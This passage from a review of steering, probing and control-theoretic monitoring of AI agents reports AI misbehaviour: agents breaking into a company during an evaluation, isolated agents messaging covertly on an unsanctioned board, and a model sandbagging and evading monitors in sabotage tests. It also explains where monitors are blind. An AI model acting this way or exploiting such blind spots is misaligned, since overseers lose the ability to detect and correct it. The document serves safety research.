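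The cosine with the mean difference predicts some of this. At λ equal to the average variance, the cosine ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, and Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard as with the mean difference before reaching the limit on side effects. Multiplying the two numbers roughly predicts the steering effect relative to that of the mean difference. The predictions had correlations of 0.91 or more with the results along the family, but some were far off. For truthfulness in Gemma, the predicted effect was 33% of the mean difference's, and the measured effect was 64%.

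Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another. They fitted one matrix that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and another that predicts A's from B's. A steering vector moves from A to B through the first matrix, but a probe moves from A to B through the transpose of the second, just as states and covectors transform differently in a linear system. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance accuracy, and transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect.

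Reading a concept therefore seems to transfer better than changing it, although the evidence is tentative. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The matrices also predicted activations less accurately on texts about the concepts than on the neutral texts used to fit them, so errors in the matrices may explain part of the loss in steering.

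In a further experiment, models answered factual questions and could reply "I don't know". The concept was whether the model could find a correct answer. Adding the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often. The share of these replies rose by 18–44 percentage points on questions where a model had given wrong answers inconsistently, compared with 2–5 points where it had consistently repeated a wrong answer.

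This seems to contradict the experiment with made-up countries, in which adding a mean difference made refusals rarer. Differences in labelling probably explain some of the disagreement. Galeone and colleagues compared made-up entities with real ones, regardless of how the model answered. Sadeghi and Becker based their labels on the model's own answers, and the model already said "I don't know" to 68–92% of the questions with no correct answer. Their mean difference was therefore mostly between questions on which the model would abstain and questions it would answer correctly, so it contained information about the behaviour they wanted to produce.

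### Empathy and risk-taking

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) examines two kinds of empathy in replies to people who describe their problems: sharing someone's feelings and showing an understanding of their experience. For each kind, Jisun calculated the difference between mean activations on conversations with high and low ratings in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B. Both kinds were detectable, even after a correction for surface wording.

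Adding the direction for shared feelings raised an automatic empathy score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 2. These gains were only about 26%, 8% and 4% of the difference in score between each model's ordinary replies to emotional and neutral prompts.

It isn't clear that a human reader would notice. In a calibration test on pairs of replies, six volunteers picked the expected reply as warmer in 23 of 42 judgements, barely better than guessing, so the panel could not settle the question. The flat results for the second kind of empathy are even harder to interpret, because the automatic classifier couldn't reliably distinguish replies written to show more or less understanding when they were equally warm. Jisun therefore describes that steering effect as unmeasurable rather than absent.

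In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied risk-taking with Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper and fewer after the loss is final, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to calculate the mean difference in activations between outcomes described as open and outcomes described as final. At layer 18, the direction of this difference also separated new prompts of the two kinds.

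They then steered the model on 648 prompts where it had to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero at every steering strength. Among the valid answers, the average wager rose by 7–15 francs whether they steered towards "final" or "open".

This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, because they detected the concept of a final outcome but tried to change the model's wagers. In their tests without steering, language models did not reliably reproduce the human realization effect. A steering vector could therefore have changed whether Gemma treated a loss as final without changing its wager in any consistent direction. When they asked the model directly whether an outcome was final, steering raised the share of "final" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%.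 Even this effect was small, and it is uncertain because some prompts mistakenly contained the instructions twice.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Yao and colleagues give the example of language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Linear probes can identify them easily, since the covector that points towards Monday has its highest value on Monday. But no single steering vector moves every day to the next. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), and the vector between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), so the vector between them is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the Monday–Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point outside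 the circle and far from Friday. Rotating by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next.

Rotation can also be used as a general steering method that turns the activations towards a target direction without changing their length. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version that acts only when the cosine between the activations and the direction meets a condition. In the four cases where rotation reached the same side effect as addition, the best probe was again not the best direction for steering, so curving the path did not remove the gap. But their method still rotated towards one fixed direction, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a method that followed a circle in the model's own activations.

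### Why the results differ

| Study | Direction added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | found by training a detector, at every layer | steers many concepts |
| Galeone and colleagues | mean difference | fewer refusals, the opposite of the aim |
| Galeone and colleagues | hand-built from output rows | fewer invented answers |
| Sadeghi and Becker | a family from detector to mean difference | strongest nearer the mean difference |
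| Jisun | mean difference | 4–26% of the natural gap |
| Walsh and Barkett | mean difference | median change of zero |

Choosing the wrong end of the family can't explain all the failures. Jisun and Walsh and Barkett used mean differences, and Galeone and colleagues also used them when steering backfired. A mean difference contains everything that differs between two sets of texts, so it steers well only if the later layers use those differences to produce the intended behaviour.

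The type of behaviour is a more likely explanation. Steering succeeds most clearly on language, style and formatting, which affect the words a model writes almost immediately. Admitting ignorance or choosing a wager may require the model to combine the concept with other information over several layers.

Another difference is whether the texts used to find the direction resemble the situation where it is applied. Jisun found that a direction calculated while the model read conversations had a cosine similarity of only 0.13–0.20 with one calculated while it wrote its own replies. But matching the texts to the situation is not always enough, since steering along the second direction did not reliably control that kind of empathy either.

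Beaglehole and colleagues steer at every layer and every token, while Walsh and Barkett steer at one layer and only at the latest token, so the rest of the network can more easily override the change. The standards for success also differ, from a few convincing passages of Shakespearean English, which show that steering is possible, to an average over hundreds of prompts, which shows how reliable it is.

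Sadeghi and Becker provide the strongest evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering it, because they held the model, concept and side effect fixed while changing the direction. Their result covers two concepts in three models of up to 12 billion parameters, and they calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them in the usual way. The result doesn't rule out using a probe's direction to steer, which had almost no drawback for sentiment in their main experiments.

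## What the theory supports for monitoring AI agents

The duality theorem is of almost no direct use for monitoring agents, because it requires transposing a system's matrices, and nobody has those matrices for an agent at work. Control engineers usually start a safety analysis from explicit equations. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) that a trained network contains its rules only implicitly, so the engineers' methods do not carry over directly.

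A few results from the theory of observability need so few assumptions that they apply to AI agents as theorems. Others are local approximations, which hold near one trajectory. The rest are analogies, which can help in choosing what to check but can't guarantee the answer.

### Monitors with a shared blind spot

Suppose several monitors watch the same linear system. A state is unobservable to the group exactly when it is unobservable to every monitor, because the group's output is zero exactly when all the monitors read zero. A second speedometer on the cart therefore gives no more information about its position than the first. This theorem doesn't depend on linearity. In any noiseless system, if two states give each monitor the same readings under every input, they give the whole group the same readings.

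One exception is possible when readings are random. Suppose the first monitor reports the result of a coin toss, and the second reports the same result if a machine is faulty and the opposite result if it is working. Neither report alone reveals anything about the machine, but comparing them shows whether it is faulty.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the theory to a simple model of an agent. The state is two or three risk levels. For a coding agent, these might be how often it performs destructive operations, how far it strays from its task and how many privileges it has. The levels fluctuate randomly around normal values, and a linear rule pulls them back toward those values. When the agent starts to misbehave, a constant push moves the levels in some direction. The monitors take noisy readings at regular intervals.

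In this model, monitors can't detect a push if none of them measures it or anything it affects. Taking readings more often or more precisely doesn't help, and neither does adding monitors of the same kind. If every monitor of a coding agent counts destructive operations and none records their targets, the monitors can't distinguish changes to a scratch copy from changes to the main code. Adding a monitor that records the targets would help more than adding more counters.

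The proof assumes that misbehaviour changes only the average readings. If it also made them more erratic, a monitor could detect that. Nagaraj and Lee call their linear model a "deliberate caricature" of real agents, and nobody can list a real agent's hidden directions. The result about pushes is therefore only an analogy for real agents, but it suggests asking what a proposed monitor would measure that the existing ones don't.

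Monitors can also share errors. Suppose each reading has error variance σ² and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The average of N monitors then has error variance

σ²(r + (1 − r)/N)

With r = 0.2, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.28σ². A thousand reduce it to just over 0.2σ², and no number of monitors can reduce it below 0.2σ². Monitors that all parse the same audit log have this problem, and monitors that all use the same language model as a judge probably do too. Shared errors are less serious than a blind direction, because monitors can average them out over time if the errors change from one reading to the next.

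### Inputs that nobody recorded

The rank test for observability assumes that the observer knows the inputs. Someone monitoring an agent may have everything it wrote but not the web pages it read, the results its tools returned or the messages it received.

For the cart with a position sensor, unrecorded pushes don't hide the initial velocity, as shown earlier, but unrecorded shifts of the position do. The observer can also work out each push two steps later:

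u(t) = y(t+2) − 2y(t+1) + y(t)

For positions of 10, 12 and 15, the push was 15 − 24 + 10 = 1.

The outputs of a linear system determine its initial state without a record of the inputs if and only if no input can keep the output at zero from a nonzero initial state. Pushes can't keep the cart's position at zero from such a state, because if the position stays at zero, the velocity must be zero too. But if the cart starts at position 0 with velocity 2, shifting it by −2 at every step keeps it there.

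Even when the observer can work out the state without a record of the pushes, its estimates are less accurate. Suppose each position reading has an independent error with variance 1. When the observer knows the pushes, ten readings reduce the variance of the estimated initial velocity to about 0.012. When the pushes are unknown and could have any size, more readings don't reduce the variance below 2, because each new reading comes with a new unknown push. The estimate of a push has variance 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

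These theorems are about linear systems and apply to agents only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a company may learn more by recording tool results and incoming messages than by adding another monitor of the agent's text.

The monitor's model of the system can also leave out a channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A monitor that treats each agent as a separate system omits this channel, so it can reconstruct the wrong state even with a complete log of the inputs in its model.

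### Logs and chosen tests

Chosen inputs can reveal parts of a nonlinear system that a passive log misses, and logs of ordinary use can reveal parts that no test from a clean start would reach. That is a good reason to collect both for an agent, though nobody has proved how much either reveals about one.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests one kind of test in which a monitor questions the agent. Each question is an input that stays in the agent's context and can change what the agent does next. The monitor can avoid this by questioning a copy that starts from the same context and files. Engineers can often copy a language model's state exactly, which is rarely possible with a physical machine in the middle of a task.

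*Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that testing can also change a model's behaviour, because models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. Test results may therefore not show how an agent behaves in ordinary use. Ordinary logs are less prone to this problem, but they may not include the situation that matters.

### Detecting trouble in time

Monitors usually need several readings before the evidence is strong enough to justify an alarm. If misbehaviour shifts the average of Gaussian readings, a standard approximation gives the expected delay before an alarm as

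Δ(½ + log(1/α)/D)

Here Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and D is the average amount of evidence in each reading. Nagaraj and Lee work through an example of a trading agent whose borrowing drifts towards a limit it will reach in 20 seconds. With α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, an alarm takes about 35 readings on average. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the expected delay is 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. If it checks every 30 seconds, the expected delay is more than 17 minutes. To bring the average below 20 seconds, the interval between checks has to be shorter than about 0.57 seconds, and some alarms will still come later than average.

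Accepting more false alarms also shortens the delay. Raising α to 0.1 cuts the expected number of readings from 35 to about 12, although the approximation is rougher when false alarms are frequent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again.

Reaction time also counts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the safety of its latest flagship model, describes an internal monitoring system that alerts people who can stop the model's work. If someone takes five minutes to respond to an alert, that adds five minutes to the delay, however quickly the software detected the problem.

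Some actions leave no time to react. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, happen at random at a rate Λ that monitoring and intervention can't change. The probability of at least one such action in time T is then 1 − e^(−ΛT). If they happen once every thousand days on average, the probability over a year is about 31%.

The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that intervention doesn't affect the rate. This assumption rules out stopping an agent after it has started to behave suspiciously but before it has done anything irreversible. Suppose that, once an agent has gone wrong, it takes an irreversible action after an hour on average. If a monitor stops it after six minutes, the chance that it has already taken the action is about 10%. Without the monitor, it will almost certainly take the action eventually.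 Monitoring is useless only against irreversible actions that come without a warning the monitor can detect in time.

A monitor that responds only after one of those actions is complete can't prevent it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on control theory. Operators can instead remove the agent's ability to take the action or require a check first. For example, a company can take away a coding agent's access to the live database, and trading firms enforce hard limits before an order reaches the exchange. Operators can also delay the action's final effect. If a payment waits an hour for confirmation, it can be reversed during that hour, so a monitor that needs ten minutes has time to stop it.

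### How much a learned state contains

When an agent learns its own internal representation, engineers can't simply check whether the state includes the variable they care about. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured this for robots controlled through a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. The network turns camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a safety controller uses only those numbers.

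In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The safety controller lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when the system had both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues estimated the *mutual information* between the encoded images and the safety label, meaning how much the images reduce uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot:

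I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before seeing the image X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the image gives about the label. A linear probe was trained to predict the label, and its errors were used to calculate a lower bound on this information. The ordinary camera removed at least 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared camera at least 80%. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, with the probe right 87% of the time with the ordinary camera and 97% with the infrared one, but accuracy can be high simply because most examples are safe. When safe and unsafe examples had equal weight, its accuracy was 63% with the ordinary camera and 98% with the infrared one.

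This measurement is a statistical counterpart of functional observability. Both concern one quantity instead of the whole state, but the measurement gives an amount instead of a yes or no. It is not a proof, because a low score may mean either that the information is missing or that a linear probe can't extract it, and because any score applies only to situations like those in the data.

The second task was to tilt an opaque bottle without spilling rice. The ordinary camera scored 96% because a spill is easy to see, but it couldn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once.

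The bottle illustrates the difference between observability and constructibility. Once rice lands on the plate, an observer can work out that the bottle was full, so later readings determine the earlier state. A monitor that has to prevent the spill must determine this from the readings it already has. Similarly, an agent's log can show why the agent deleted a file even if the entries before the deletion were not enough to predict it. A successful investigation is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could have raised the alarm in time.

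Kim and colleagues reduced both problems for robots that have only an ordinary camera when deployed. For the wax, they trained the world model with data from the additional sensor. For the rice, they adjusted the controller's caution based on how well the model predicts failures. The robots became safer but also more cautious.

### Training an agent to reveal its state

A monitor can sometimes infer an agent's state from its actions alone. In a linear system where the agent chooses its inputs by the rule u = −Kx, the state evolves according to A − BK, and a monitor that sees only the inputs has the output matrix −K. The monitor can infer the state exactly when the pair (A − BK, −K) passes the rank test for observability.

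Suppose the agent is the controller that stops the ordinary cart at zero in two steps, u = −(x₁ + 2x₂). From position 10 and velocity 2, it pushes by −14 and then by 12. The first push equals minus the position minus twice the velocity, and the second equals the position plus the velocity. A monitor that knows the rule can solve these two equations for the starting position and velocity without any sensor on the cart. If the agent controls the same cart but only brakes, with u = −x₂, its pushes are −2 and then zero wherever the cart is on the track, so the monitor can't work out the position from them.

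In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) trained an agent so that its actions would reveal more about its state. The agent steers a simulated aircraft that must stay near a target. A monitor receives only the steering commands, but it also has the aircraft's equations and the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns states into commands. It uses a nonlinear version of the Kalman filter to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target.

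A natural solution to the task is to fly in a steady circle around the target. The steering command is then the same at every point on the circle, so the monitor can tell from it that the aircraft is circling but not where on the circle it is. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore trained one policy that was rewarded only for staying near the target and another that was also rewarded when the monitor's estimates were accurate.

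Both policies were tested on 14,500 simulated flights of up to 200 seconds. At the end of the flight, the monitor's position estimate was within 10 metres of the aircraft's true position in about 60% of flights with the first policy and 90% with the second. With the first policy, the monitor lost track of the aircraft completely in about 32% of flights. Even excluding those flights, the first policy's median error was 3.85 metres, compared with 1.29 metres for the second.

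The reward for staying near the target fell only slightly, from 80.1 to 79.1 (1.2%) at the 80th percentile. Training took almost five times as many simulation steps. Both policies still produced roughly circular flight paths, but the second policy's path was slightly off-centre.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird explain the improvement by linearizing the system at each moment and calculating its observability matrix. Under both policies, one direction of the state was practically invisible at every moment. But that direction changed during the flight, so a sequence of commands could reveal directions that were hidden at individual moments. Over about the last 50 seconds (two circuits), the second policy made every direction visible.

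It's unclear how far this result extends to AI agents. Many flight paths keep an aircraft near a target almost equally well, so the agent could choose one that made its position easier to estimate without performing much worse. Other tasks may offer less choice. The monitor also had an exact copy of the policy and of the aircraft's equations. During training, the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position, so the reward could depend on whether the monitor's estimate was correct, but nobody has a similar record of a language model's intentions.

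### Chain of thought as an output

A company that records the prompt and every token a model writes, including its chain of thought, has the model's whole context. Further training can't change that, but it can change how easily a monitor can work out from the tokens whether the agent intends to cheat. Control theory therefore offers only an analogy here, in which the chain of thought is a sensor whose calibration shifts as the model learns.

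*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks a transformer has to. Within a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so to use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model must write a token and read it back. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step of a calculation, a chain of 1,000 dependent steps needs ten passes through the network, with written text between them.

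This doesn't guarantee that people can read the text or that it includes the incriminating part of the reasoning. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. A model's tendency to write out its reasoning is less reliable than its need to, because training may remove the tendency or the model may override it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes several ways in which development could make the text less informative:

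- Training that rewards only correct results puts no value on readable English, so the reasoning may drift away from it as companies do more such training.
- Rewarding a chain of thought for being short or inoffensive can make it a worse record of how the model reached its decision.
- Training the final answers to look good can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures can let a model do more reasoning in its activations before it writes anything.

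The last of these became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quoted safety experts who objected to the use of *looped* transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In the example above, looping the 100 layers four times would reduce the ten passes to three. The experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which other companies could follow until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

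Developers have to measure such a change to notice it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes having a language model rate a chain of thought for legibility and coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. These ratings are easy to collect, but a chain of thought may be clear and complete without showing the reasoning the model used. Developers can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. A more direct test is to measure how often a monitor catches an agent that misbehaves in a realistic simulation.

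OpenAI used tests of misbehaviour to measure the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. OpenAI ran the tests in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

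OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down.

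These adversarial tests illustrate why monitors need chosen inputs. Ordinary logs might never have revealed that Astra can evade monitoring. But OpenAI instructed the model to evade it, so the tests don't show how often it would try without being asked.

The decline in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of cases, and so flags 1.6% of tasks. That rate would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40% of cases. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, so the first explanation may well be right. But if the flags depend on the chain of thought, we can't tell from their number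 alone. OpenAI cautions in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Probes on activations are one candidate. They can't add information to a complete record of the context, but they may make some of that information much easier to extract. Even if a probe finds a direction that detects a problem, steering the model along that direction may not correct it.

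Developers may also be able to train models to be more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that maximises the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. In three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models without this problem, it helped both monitors that read the text and probes predict unsafe behaviour better.

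Anwar and colleagues reward the chain of thought directly, despite the warning against doing so, but they reward it for being informative about the output, not for looking safe. Their objective is still a substitute for the information a monitor needs. A model could maximise it by stating each action just before taking it, without giving the reason or leaving anyone time to intervene. The improved prediction of unsafe behaviour is therefore more convincing evidence than a higher value of the objective.

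A model might also learn to write for one particular monitor, much as the aircraft's policy adapted to one particular filter. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests models in a way that can detect this. It compares three training methods on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, and scores each model before and after training with three monitors on 12 tasks. None of the monitors is the model that judges the reasoning during reinforcement learning, although one comes from the same Qwen family. If scores also rise with the other two monitors, the gain is less likely to be an adaptation to the judge.
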